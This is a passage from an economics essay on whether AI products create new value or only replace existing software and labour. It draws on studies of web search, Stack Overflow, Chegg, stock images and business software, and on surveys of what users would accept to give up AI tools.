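Society would do best with three firms, but seven enter. The extra four lower the price from $13 to $8.50, and buyers gain $6.6 million a month. But the industry's profits fall by $9.1 million a month, partly because it now pays for seven apps that do the same thing, so society is about $2.5 million a month worse off.

Real products are rarely identical, and variety can reverse this result. A new firm whose product suits some people better creates more value than it can collect from them, so there may be too few firms instead of too many.

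Coding agents also reduce set-up costs. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the waste disappears as set-up costs approach zero, if competition pushes prices down to cost. Many clones may therefore be fairly harmless if each took a weekend to make. But set-up costs include the cost of getting noticed. Hausman reports that launching a cereal took $20 million to $40 million of advertising and promotion in the first year.

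### When AI replaces a person

Many AI products replace labour rather than other software. The basic model in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) separates two kinds of gain. If AI does a job that a person used to do, society gains *c*ₕ − *c*ₐ, the person's cost minus the AI's cost. If nobody did the job before, society gains *b* − *c*ₐ, the benefit of the job minus the AI's cost.

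Replacing a person with an AI that costs only slightly less saves almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call such technologies "so-so" because they replace workers while barely raising productivity. Suppose a support agent costs a company $5 per question and a chatbot costs $4.80. The company has a reason to switch, but workers lose $5 in wages for every 20 cents saved. If customers value the chatbot's answer even 50 cents less than the agent's, society is worse off.

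If a much better chatbot does $5 worth of agents' work for 50 cents, the agents lose $5 in wages. But it also saves $4.50, which can lead to lower prices and more spending on other things that people make. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore think mediocre automation threatens workers more than brilliant automation does. Some technologies also create new tasks for people, which directly raises demand for labour.

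Companies sometimes automate work even when it saves nothing. MIT Sloan reports Acemoglu's example of Tesla, which tried to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later called it a mistake.

A new application isn't always worth more than a replacement. Suppose a freelance programmer would charge $2,000 for a membership app, and an AI can make it for $20. A business that would have hired the programmer saves $1,980. A choir treasurer who would have paid at most $300 gains $280. People who could have bought something before and chose not to probably valued it at less than the old price. A new application therefore creates more total value than a replacement only if it reaches many such people, or if it does something that no one could previously buy at any price, as AlphaFold did.

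This reasoning measures value by what people would pay, which depends on their income. A poor family that gets its first translation of a tax letter may benefit far more than a rich family that saves a translator's fee, even though the poor family would have paid less for the translation.

### Four practical tests

Analysts rarely know a product's demand curve, but they can look for signs of what it replaced.

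The right comparison is with how users did a particular job before, not with the whole product they used. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) points out that a company may pay for a professional image editor but need it only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds. A tool that the company builds with AI can replace the editor without matching all its features. But the tool has to do the job well enough and keep working, and the comparison has to include the cost of checking it, maintaining it and dealing with failures.

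A product's value to its users depends on what they would do if it vanished, and that changes as rivals appear. In early 2023, someone who lost ChatGPT might have gone back to a search engine, but today they would probably open Gemini or Claude. Most users would therefore lose little if any one assistant disappeared, but they could lose a great deal if all of them did. Adding up the value of each brand, measured this way, would badly understate the value of the whole category.

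**Did total use or spending in the category grow?** If a product only takes customers from its rivals, total use should stay about the same. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* applied this idea by comparing how much people listened to radio in 135 American metropolitan areas with different numbers of stations. The number of new iPhone apps doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by 2%, so by the same test, the new apps seem mostly to have taken customers from rivals.

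Use is a safer guide to value than spending. In the worked example, the clone raised the number of users by 75% but cut spending by 56%. Spending can also grow while some buyers leave. Malo and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against a software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents, yet purchased software gained a larger share of US investment. One possible reason is that cheaper development creates demand. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheaper development can make it worthwhile to build programs that nobody would have paid for at the old cost.

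The result also depends on how broadly one defines the category. A narrow category like "AI writing tools" will show growth even if every user came from a word processor, while a broad one like "time spent looking at screens" will hardly change whatever happens.

Low average quality isn't a reliable sign of failure either. Bresnahan and Gordon note that when films become cheaper to make, studios will make some that are barely worth watching. Similarly, people pour water on lawns because it is cheap, although the first few litres they use each day are worth far more to them than they pay.

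Any price cut brings in some new customers, so a rise in their number is weak evidence of new value. The evidence is stronger when the new customers do different work from the old ones. Most of the accountants and lawyers who now write scripts with Claude Code weren't buying programming tools before, and few would have hired a programmer for such small jobs.

A company's pricing can also help show whether its product is a new application or a cheaper copy. Bresnahan points out that the same steep demand curve that gives buyers a large surplus also lets a product's only seller charge more. An AI product probably has no close substitute if the company can raise its price without losing many users, but it does have one if the company has to match every discount.

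### Substitutes that become something new

The same product can get different results on these tests a few years apart. Bresnahan and Gordon describe the computer as either a revolutionary invention or "a much cheaper calculator, bookkeeper's binder, and typewriter rolled into one". Early buyers could reasonably have taken the second view. The spreadsheet also began as a faster way to do old arithmetic. It became something new once managers regularly used it to test many plans.

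Brynjolfsson and colleagues list cameras, alarm clocks, calculators and printed maps among the things smartphones partly replaced. But phones also offered live traffic reports, which no paper map could provide at any price.

Each new use raises what people would pay, which shifts the demand curve up. Suppose the $5 clone's customers discover uses that make it worth $10 a month more to each potential buyer. Demand becomes *Q* = 2.5 − 0.05*P*, the number of users rises to 2.25 million, and their surplus rises from $30.6 million to ½ × (50 − 5) × 2.25 = $50.6 million. Revenue rises by only $2.5 million, so an investor watching sales could easily miss the larger gain to users.

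New applications usually need other investments. Bresnahan and Gordon observe that cars were worth far less before there were good roads and places to buy petrol. Drivers also had to learn new skills, and towns gradually spread out to suit cars. An AI agent that can book a plumber likewise needs plumbers with online calendars, and customers who trust it with a credit card.

A product's original benefit can look larger than it was once people have adapted to it. Someone in a distant suburb needs a car, but their great-grandparents lived within walking distance of the shops and did not feel they needed one. If offices reorganise around AI agents, their staff may demand a very large sum to give them up. That sum would partly reflect how much the agents had improved the staff's work, and partly that they had forgotten how to do it without them.

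## What existing software and services has AI replaced?

A website that loses visitors after an AI product appears may have been losing them already, so the best studies compare people who adopted AI with similar people who hadn't, or markets that allowed AI with markets that didn't. Checking whether total use, including AI, grew also helps distinguish new value from replacement.

### Web search

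*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a November 2026 claim by OpenAI's Adam Fry that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. The figure counts only requests for which ChatGPT searches the web, and it is unclear where OpenAI got its number for Google. It also doesn't measure how many of those requests would otherwise have gone to a search engine.

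Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied how adopting ChatGPT changed web searching, using desktop computer records from American households between October 2024 and July 2025. Among 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, they compared each group of adopters with households that adopted later. Before adopting, these households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In the first four weeks after adopting, they made about 9 more a week than the comparison group. By weeks 20 to 30, they made about 14 fewer, a fall of 39%.

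The early rise in searches is hard to explain as simple replacement. Someone who starts looking for a job may use both ChatGPT and Google heavily for a month, then use both less after finding one. The later fall in searches would then have little to do with ChatGPT.

To get around this, Shi and colleagues studied a change whose timing households didn't control. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI let people use ChatGPT's web search without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that used Gemini. They detected no average change in conventional searches, though the margin of error was nearly four searches a week either way. But households that had previously searched less than most cut back by 3.7 searches a week, or 36%.

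That last result needs some caution because these households' recorded use of ChatGPT rose by only about one session every nine weeks, or one extra session for every 34 fewer searches. Some of the fall in searches could come from ChatGPT sessions they would have had anyway, which could now include a web search, or from ChatGPT use on phones, which the data leave out. But the fall in searches is too large, relative to the rise in sessions, for households to have simply swapped one tool for the other.

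Earlier research found a similar delay. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Lam) describes a study of browsing in 2022 and 2023 in which behaviour did not change until about 20 weeks after adoption. ARF, an advertising research body, puts the eventual fall in searches at more than 20%. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found a short-lived rise instead, which fits the first few weeks of the pattern Shi and colleagues observed.

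Google's search business is still growing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts third-quarter search revenue at $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. According to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), people clicked on 8% more ads and each click cost advertisers 4% more, which together account for the 12% rise in revenue.

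Growth in Google's search revenue has slowed, however, from 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) to 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Three quarters are too few to tell whether assistants are responsible.

Google searches can grow even as ChatGPT adopters search less, because adopters were a small share of the households studied. Monthly ChatGPT use peaked at about 8% of households in Shi and colleagues' data. If those households cut their searches by 39% and nobody else changed, total searches would fall by about 3%, which ordinary growth could easily offset. The effect may be larger now that more people use assistants. Google has also added AI answers to its search page, so some of its growth may itself come from people turning to AI for answers.

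AI is a greater threat to the sites that people used to reach through Google. Shi and colleagues found that people went on to another website in 31.1% of Google queries but only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. A session can contain many questions, so the gap per question may be even wider. But many sessions, such as those for drafting a letter, would not have led to a website anyway. The links people followed from ChatGPT were less likely than those from Google to lead to sites that depend on advertising. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, found a moderate fall in traffic to news publishers after generative AI arrived.

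### What households did with the time

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked at everything people in more than 200,000 American households did on their home computers between 2021 and 2024. They had difficulty isolating ChatGPT's effect on job hunters, who may start using ChatGPT and visiting job sites at the same time.

To solve this, the researchers predicted who would find ChatGPT useful from what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A household that spent much of its time on sites such as Wikipedia and the study aid Quizlet got a high score, and one that mostly watched Netflix got a low score. High scorers were more likely to take up ChatGPT, so the researchers compared them with low scorers of similar age and income in the same city. They attributed the difference in how the two groups' browsing changed between 2022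 and 2024 to ChatGPT. Economists call this the instrumental variable method.

By this estimate, adopting ChatGPT cut search sites' share of browsing time by 18 percentage points and news sites' share by 4 points, while raising games' share by 10 points. Total time on leisure sites rose, while time on "productive" sites, which included ChatGPT itself, didn't change detectably. The researchers infer that people finished their online chores faster and spent the time they saved on fun. Their model of how households divide their time implies that ChatGPT made those chores 76% to 176% more efficient.

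The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The central estimate is that leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 times to 18 times. For productive browsing, the interval runs from a fall of nearly two-thirds to almost a threefold rise, so "unchanged" means only that the estimate is too imprecise to show a rise or a fall. The efficiency gain depends on both estimates, so it is uncertain too.

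The method also assumes that browsing habits in 2021 affected later changes in browsing only through ChatGPT. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and a teenager who spent it on school websites might have moved on to games by 2024 even without AI. Blank and colleagues allow for broad differences in the kinds of site people used, and they found no sign that high scorers' browsing was already changing differently in the year before ChatGPT's release. These checks weaken the objection but don't remove it.

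### Programming questions, homework and writing

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is the clearest case of a service losing users to AI. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT, including Russian and Chinese ones. The comparison matters because Stack Overflow had already been losing activity for years.

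ChatGPT seems to have taken more than the easy questions, since experienced users cut back about as much as beginners and the average quality of posts didn't change significantly. In their study of browsing in 2022 and 2023, Padilla, Lam and two colleagues also found that people visited Stack Overflow much less after adopting a chatbot. They found no significant effect on Wikipedia, Reddit or social media, which people visit for more than a quick answer. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow traffic collapses as AI tools reshape how developers code* describes Stack Overflow's continued decline.

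Programmers almost certainly get more questions answered today than in 2022, so total use has grown. But user counts don't measure the loss of public answers. An answer on Stack Overflow might help thousands of people who later had the same problem, while an answer in a private chat helps one person. AI models also learned from those public answers.

Chegg, which sells homework help by subscription, is the best-known example of a company that has lost business to AI. In May 2023 its shares lost almost half their value in a day, after its chief executive said ChatGPT was affecting the number of new customers. Its accounts show that revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was down 43% on a year earlier. UCLA Anderson Review groups Chegg with Stack Overflow as businesses whose whole function a chatbot could take over and whose customers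 were among the first to try one.

There is no comparison group for Chegg's revenue, which had already fallen about 1% in 2022, as students returned to campus after the pandemic. Chegg also blames Google, which it sued in 2025 over AI summaries that answer students' questions before the students reach Chegg's site. AI may therefore have replaced both Chegg's product and the search results that brought it customers.

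Studies disagree about whether chatbots have reduced the use of education sites as a whole. Padilla and Lam found a significant drop in visits after people adopted chatbots, while Blank and colleagues found no significant change in the share of time spent on these sites. One likely reason is that the category includes course platforms such as Canvas, where students still have to hand in their homework even if a chatbot did it. Total use of homework help has probably grown, because many of the students who ask ChatGPT for tutoring never paid for Chegg.

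The evidence on writing tools is thinner. Huxiu's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026), which reports on charts from Andreessen Horowitz, names Grammarly as a specialised tool that general assistants have squeezed. But Blank and colleagues found that people spent more time than usual on Grammarly and QuillBot, which rewords text, in the half-hours when they also used ChatGPT. The study compared them with similar households that never used ChatGPT, at the same time of day. People may draft in ChatGPT and polish the text in other tools, or the sample may include students who were trying many tools to finish an essay.

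Grammarly is a private company, so it doesn't publish accounts that could show whether AI has replaced its grammar checker. In 2025 it bought an email app called Superhuman and took its name, which suggests that it no longer expected to rely on grammar checking alone.

### Stock images

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) describes the stock-photo marketplace where AI pictures crowded out existing sellers. The website, one of the largest of its kind, began to accept AI-made pictures in December 2022 as long as artists labelled them. For legal reasons, it continued to ban AI pictures of real brands, so an artist could sell an AI picture of a coffee cup but not of a Starbucks cup.

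The ban created a comparison group. The researchers defined 1,841 small markets, 395 of them for brands, by search terms such as "road rage" or "tennis ball". As in the customer support study, they used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the markets without AI from the change in the markets that allowed it.

| Outcome | Effect of admitting AI |
|---|---|
| Artists active each month | +88% |
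| Artists not using AI | −23% |
| New images each month | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Variety of images | +28% to +35% |
| Predicted quality of new images | +2% |

Sales of other pictures fell substantially, so buyers clearly treated AI pictures as substitutes. But the site added about seven AI images for each conventional image no longer made. It gained about 4,900 images a month overall even though artists without AI made about 800 fewer, so it must have gained about 5,700 AI images.

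Sales grew by only half as much as supply, so the average picture's chance of selling fell by about a fifth. Artists who use AI can make up for this by producing more, but a photographer who has to hire a model and travel to a location can't do so as easily. Artists who didn't use AI left markets for pictures without people in larger numbers than markets for pictures of people. The signed release required from anyone shown in a picture may have protected photographers. In some niche markets, almost all production moved to AI.

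The researchers used software to measure the pictures' variety and quality. To measure variety, they converted each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, then calculated how far it was from the average picture previously on sale in that market. To measure quality, they trained a program on older pictures to predict which would sell. A high score means that a picture resembles those that buyers used to choose, so it is an imperfect measure of quality.

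The 39% growth in sales may also overstate the benefit. Some buyers may have switched from a branded picture to an AI picture without a brand, which would lower sales in the comparison group and exaggerate the effect. Others may have come from rival websites, whose losses Goldberg and Lam couldn't see. Buyers pay a monthly fee for a set number of pictures, so they can use more of their allowance without spending more. Goldberg and Lam also couldn't count people who stopped buying stock images because they could now generate their own. They think few people did this, because customers pay the site largely for pictures that are legally safe to use.

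### Business software

In early February 2026, investors sold off software shares after Anthropic released add-ons that let its office agent, Claude Cowork, do legal, sales and financial work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, lost about 16% of its value in a day. Investors feared that companies would stop renting software and instead use AI agents or programs they built themselves with AI.

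A fall in share prices shows what investors expect, which can change a great deal before a single customer leaves. Suppose a software company earns $100 million a year and investors require a 10% return. If they expect its earnings to grow by 6% a year forever, the company is worth

100 / (0.10 − 0.06) = $2,500 million

If they lower their forecast to 4%, its value falls by a third, to 100 / (0.10 − 0.04) = $1,667 million, even though its revenue this year is unchanged.

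ServiceNow, whose software companies use to manage internal requests, is an example of that gap. A few days before the February sell-off, it reported that its subscription revenue had grown by about a fifth, but its shares fell. Revenue also changes slowly because business customers often sign contracts for one to three years, so a company that decided in February 2026 to build its own replacement might keep paying its old supplier until 2028.

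Spending data so far give little support to the idea that companies are cancelling software en masse. Purchased software has gained a larger share of US investment, even though many organisations in a survey cited by Malo and colleagues preferred to build their own. Companies may be skipping small tools and spending more on large ones. Much of the growth could also be spending on AI itself, in which case older suppliers might still be losing ground.

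Younger software companies look weaker. Huxiu cites figures from the bank SVB showing that median revenue growth in several technology sectors fell from 40–70% in early 2022 to 15–30%. But that period starts almost a year before ChatGPT, and interest rates rose sharply during it. More than a third of the start-ups that SVB counted as failing in 2026 dated from 2019 to 2021, when start-ups could raise money unusually cheaply. Without a comparison group of companies that AI can't easily replace, these figures don't show how much of the weakness is due to AI and how much to the end of cheap funding.

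Klarna is the most famous case of a company cancelling its software. In 2024 its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, said the firm had dropped Salesforce, which it used for customer records, and would drop Workday, which it used for staff records. Many people concluded that AI had replaced both, but in March 2025 Siemiatkowski explained that Klarna hadn't swapped them for a language model. It had combined its scattered data in its own systems, built partly with AI coding tools on another supplier's database. He doubted that many other companies would do the same.

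A cancelled subscription is therefore poor evidence by itself. Klarna took on the cost of building and maintaining the replacement and still bought software from other companies. Companies that announce such projects rarely publish those costs.

### Private copies, free clones and tinkering

Individuals can replace software too. Brown (2026), a technology consultant, sorted a year of AI projects into three groups in *Where the New Ideas in AI Are Showing Up*. In the first, people build private versions of tools they used to pay for so they can cancel the subscription. In the second, they rebuild existing products as free clones. In the third, probably the largest, they build things because it has become easy and they want to see what happens. Brown saw little that was new for a broad market, apart from tools for managing AI.

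Most of what people save with a private copy is money that the original's maker loses, as with the clone in the worked example. A free clone also helps people who wouldn't have paid for the original. Projects in the third pile are closer to a hobby, like building a model railway, and people get value mostly from making them.

App sales hint that AI assistants have replaced some other apps. According to Huxiu, US spending on apps rose by only 2% between December 2024 and August 2026, and time spent in them rose by 7%. Spending on productivity apps roughly doubled, mainly because of ChatGPT and other assistants. Spending on all other apps must therefore have fallen, unless productivity apps started with less than 2% of the total. The comparison slightly understates growth, because people tend to spend more on apps in December, when many get new phones. App store figures also exclude payments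 made on an app's own website. The figures don't show whether the people who began to pay for assistants were the ones who spent less on other apps.

Brown then looked for evidence that the gloomy view was wrong, and found a good deal outside the places where software builders show off their work:

- Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a deadly lung disease and to design a drug for it. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 ml of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. Only 18 patients received that dose, but a trial planned for 320 patients began in September 2026.
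- The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI model alongside its physics model since February 2025. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones up to 20% more accurately and uses about a thousandth of the energy.
- In Nigeria, pupils who used an AI tutor after school for six weeks made gains that researchers equated to nearly two years of typical learning. Teachers supported them, so the AI may not deserve all the credit.
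- FarmerChat, which gives farming advice, has nearly 600,000 users. In a survey of 450 Kenyan farmers, 83% said they had never used a service like it before.

Not all of these applications are new. The weather model is a better and cheaper substitute for an existing forecast. FarmerChat has the most direct evidence of new use, because its users were asked what they had before. Most of the Kenyan farmers had no similar service, although some may have relied on neighbours or a visiting adviser.

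### Can novelty be measured?

Brown's piles depend on one person's reading and judgment. Researchers have tried to measure novelty more systematically, with mixed results.

Brown describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which some writers received story ideas from GPT-4 and others worked alone. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative and enjoyable, but those stories were also more alike. Similarly, a study of 41.3 million research papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but that AI use shrank the range of topics by nearly 5%. Most of that AI was older machine learning, not chatbots, and scientists who were already productive may have been quicker to adopt it.

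In the stock-image study, by contrast, variety rose by about a third. Incentives may explain the difference. Doshi and Hauser's writers had no reason to avoid resembling one another, whereas stock-image buyers prefer pictures that nobody has used before, and the website rejects images that are too similar. If so, whether AI makes products more alike depends partly on whether sellers benefit from being different, and in app stores they benefit only a little.

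American medical regulation provides an unintended measure of how new AI devices are. Brown reports that 96.2% of the 1,430 AI devices in one analysis of authorisations since 1995 took a route that requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This figure may overstate how much the devices imitate existing ones, because the alternative routes are usually slower and more expensive, which gives companies good reason to stress the similarities.

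Apps and start-ups could be measured in a similar way. The economists Jorge Guzman and Aishen Li have scored new companies by how much the text of their early websites differs from that of other firms. Researchers could use the same method to test whether apps made since coding agents arrived are closer copies of older apps, but there is no established measure of this yet. The scores could also be wrong, because a company can describe a clone in fresh language, or describe a new product in familiar words so that customers understand it.

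### Where AI replaced, and where it added

| Category | Comparison group | Who lost out | Total use, including AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Later adopters; Gemini users | Websites more than Google | Grew |
| Programming questions | Similar sites with little access to ChatGPT | Stack Overflow | Almost certainly grew |
| Homework help | None for Chegg's revenue | Chegg | Probably grew |
| Writing tools | Similar households without ChatGPT | Unclear | Unknown |
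| Stock images | Pictures of brands | Artists without AI | Sales grew on one website |
| Business software | None | Shareholders, so far | Spending grew |
| Personal software | None | Perhaps makers of small paid apps | Unknown |

None of these categories shows pure replacement. Private copies of paid tools and the new apps that have hardly raised total downloads come closest. In information services and stock images, AI took users from existing suppliers while total use grew, although some of that growth may be use that moved from suppliers the studies didn't cover.

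The largest gap in the evidence is about subscription software. Suppliers rarely reveal why customers leave, and the customers who announce that they have built a replacement aren't typical. For consumers, researchers could use card records to compare households that start paying for an AI assistant with similar households that don't, and see which subscriptions each group cancels over the next year. For companies, they could use purchasing records that also include the cost of maintaining any replacements the companies built.

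## How much is AI worth to the people who use it?

Cancelled subscriptions could show what AI has replaced, but not how much better off its users are. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, doesn't show that either, because it adds up what people spend on final goods and services. A free ChatGPT answer counts as zero, however useful it was.

GDP can also miss improvements in products that people do pay for, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues show with the example of phone cameras. Suppose everyone buys a $300 phone and a $200 camera every year, until phone makers add an equally good camera at no extra charge. These products then contribute $200 less per person to GDP, unless statisticians adjust for the better phone. Consumer surplus rises by $200, because people have everything they had before and $200 left over.

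Many free services earn money from advertising, which GDP includes. But advertisers pay the same for a viewer's attention whether the viewer is bored or delighted, so their spending is a poor measure of what users gain.

### Paying people to go without

Economists can value a free product by estimating people's willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up the product for a set time.

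In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered each American Facebook user in their study a single amount between $1 and $1,000 to leave the site for a month. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers picked one respondent in 200, carried out that person's choice, and checked that anyone who took the money stayed off Facebook. Half of users would have left for about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, although the margins of error were too wide to show that the amount had fallen.

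Willingness to accept (WTA) already accounts for the price people pay. Someone who values a chat assistant at $50 a month and pays $20 for it would save that $20 by giving it up, so $30 would make up for the loss. WTA therefore equals consumer surplus, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains.

### A survey of AI users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used the same method for AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and another 1,908 in March 2026. Each person received one random offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. This time the offers were hypothetical.

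The researchers then fitted a logit model, which gives the chance that a user accepts an offer of *p* dollars:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*α* + *β* ln *p*))

They chose *α* and *β* to match the answers as closely as possible. A larger *β* means acceptance rises faster as the offer grows. METR fits the same kind of curve to estimate AI time horizons, with minutes in place of dollars.

The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. The chance of acceptance is one half when *α* + *β* ln *p* = 0, so the median is *e*^(−*α*/*β*), which was $11.48 in 2026.

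The mean takes another step. Someone who would give up AI for $30 refuses every offer below $30, so adding up the share of users who refuse at each price gives the average value:

mean WTA = ∫ (1 − chance of accepting *p*) d*p*, from *p* = 0 to 500

This came to $124.50 a month. Multiplying by the number of users and by 12 gives the total for a year:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

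| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The paper gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 in its table of results and $2.27 in the text. The typical user's valuation rose either about threefold or about fivefold in eight months, depending on which figure is correct. A smaller survey in December 2024 had put the median at 52 cents.

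Higher valuations account for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase in total surplus, and growth in the number of users for about $19 billion. The rest comes from the two together, since the new users also had higher valuations.

By July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimated the surplus at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. All the growth since March came from additional users, while the average valuation fell slightly. The average may have fallen because the newest users are more casual, or it may have fallen by chance.

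The total depends heavily on the user count. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue. Collis multiplied 82.3 million users by the same $98 a month, so the 2025 estimate of $116 billion is higher only because it counts more users. The newer count still leaves out everyone aged 65 and over, although older people in the survey tended to value AI more.

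### A few people account for most of the value

The mean amount users would want in exchange for giving up AI is about eleven times the median. Half would accept less than the $20 that a standard subscription costs, which is consistent with the small share who pay for one. Most of the total value comes from people who would want far more.

The published mean and median imply that *β* is about 0.41. On the resulting curve, the quarter of users who would refuse $170 a month to give up AI account for almost nine-tenths of the total surplus.

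When *β* is below 1, the mean keeps growing as the range of prices widens, with no upper limit. The researchers therefore had to stop somewhere, and they stopped at their highest offer, $500. This treats anyone who would refuse $500 as valuing AI at exactly $500. The same curve gives very different totals with other caps:

| Highest value allowed per month | Mean WTA per month | Surplus per year |
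|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their $500 cap conservative because 12% of people refused even that much, and some of them would presumably have refused more. But only about a seventh of the sample, some 270 people, would have received the $500 offer, so the 12% is about 33 people. The fitted curve predicts a higher refusal rate, between 17% and 18%. At that rate, people who would refuse $500 contribute about $88 of the $124.50 average, compared with $60 at the observed rate. The calculation may therefore overstate how many people value AI this highly, even though the cap limits the value it assigns to each of them.

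Similar gaps appear when the money is real. In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) held auctions in which people bid the amount they would accept to leave Facebook. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. For a year without Facebook, the mean bid among students was $2,076 and the median was $200. In an online group, the mean was $1,921 and the median was $100.

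The estimates from those auctions also depend heavily on how researchers treat people who refuse to name a price. Of 133 students, 41 declined to bid and two asked for more than $50,000. Corrigan and colleagues left these 43 out of the averages. If they had counted them as people who valued Facebook highly, the students' median would have risen from $200 to $600.

How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they value it. The median value regular users placed on it was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users, after adjusting for other differences. Using AI at work added about $9 and having a paid subscription about $3, while a college degree made no detectable difference.

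### Value beyond the next-best option

People who consider giving up AI know they would still have search engines, office software and helpful colleagues, so their answers measure how much better AI is than whatever they would use instead. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to look up facts, and finds Google almost as good, should accept a very small payment to give it up. The low median is what one would expect if many people mainly use AI in place of search.

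This makes the survey more useful than a user count for separating new value from replacement. But people can partly substitute search and AI for each other, so adding up the payments they would want for giving up each one would understate what the two are worth together, as it would for rival assistants.

In the 2019 study, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for online maps, compared with $168 for music and $155 for messaging. Multiplied by twelve to give a yearly figure, the AI median is about $138, close to music and messaging. Search would probably get a lower figure now, because people who gave it up could turn to ChatGPT, which wasn't available in 2017. AI would probably get a higher figure if search disappeared too, since people who give up ChatGPT today can still search.

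Valuations can also rise without any improvement in AI. As programmers stop posting answers on Stack Overflow, the site becomes a worse substitute for an AI assistant, and users will want more money to give the assistant up. The survey can't separate this effect from that of better models.

The researchers found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. That suggests most users could switch assistants easily. The survey may miss some of AI's value, since people asked about "AI tools" may not think of the AI built into search results or customer service.

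### Objections to the survey

The most obvious objection is that people may not do what they say. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but argue that any bias should be similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth in value more reliable than its level. In the 2019 study, yes-or-no offers and a separate exercise ranking losses gave closely correlated results (0.91). Both were hypothetical, though, so the match is better evidence for how people ranked the products than for the dollar amounts.

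The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and may not be typical of AI users either. About a quarter of the sample had a paid AI subscription, while the card data and Pew's survey together suggest that about one user in eleven pays for one personally. The sample's figure includes subscriptions paid for by employers, which explains some of the gap. If the rest is because Prolific members use AI more than other people, the valuations are too high. But people who answer surveys for small sums may also accept small offers more readily than most, which would lower the valuations. The researchers took the number of users from other data, which corrects for how many people use AI but not for how much they use it.

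This calculation is harder for AI used at work because the employer often pays. Suppose the person who values an assistant at $50 a month has an employer who pays the $20 subscription. Giving up the assistant would save that person nothing, so they would want the full $50 to do it. The gain to society is less than $50 because the employer still pays the $20. The survey may also miss a gain to the employer, because employees have no reason to consider their employer's profits when they answer. Nearly half of the sample used AI at work, so either problem could be large.

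### Products that people would rather nobody had

A deeper objection is that WTA can be high even for a product people wish didn't exist, because they feel pressure to use it when others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media*. They tested the idea on more than 1,000 American college students.

According to a brief on *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, student users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. If the other students in their network would leave too, users were willing to pay $28 to get everyone off TikTok and $10 to get everyone off Instagram.

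The usual willingness-to-accept (WTA) question asks only how much people would need to be paid to give up a product while others keep using it, so part of the payment makes up for being left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* and found that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed. Overall welfare was positive by the standard measure but negative after the correction.

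AI could create a similar trap in schools. In an experiment reported in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for a teenager. Parents were willing to pay more when more other teenagers used AI.

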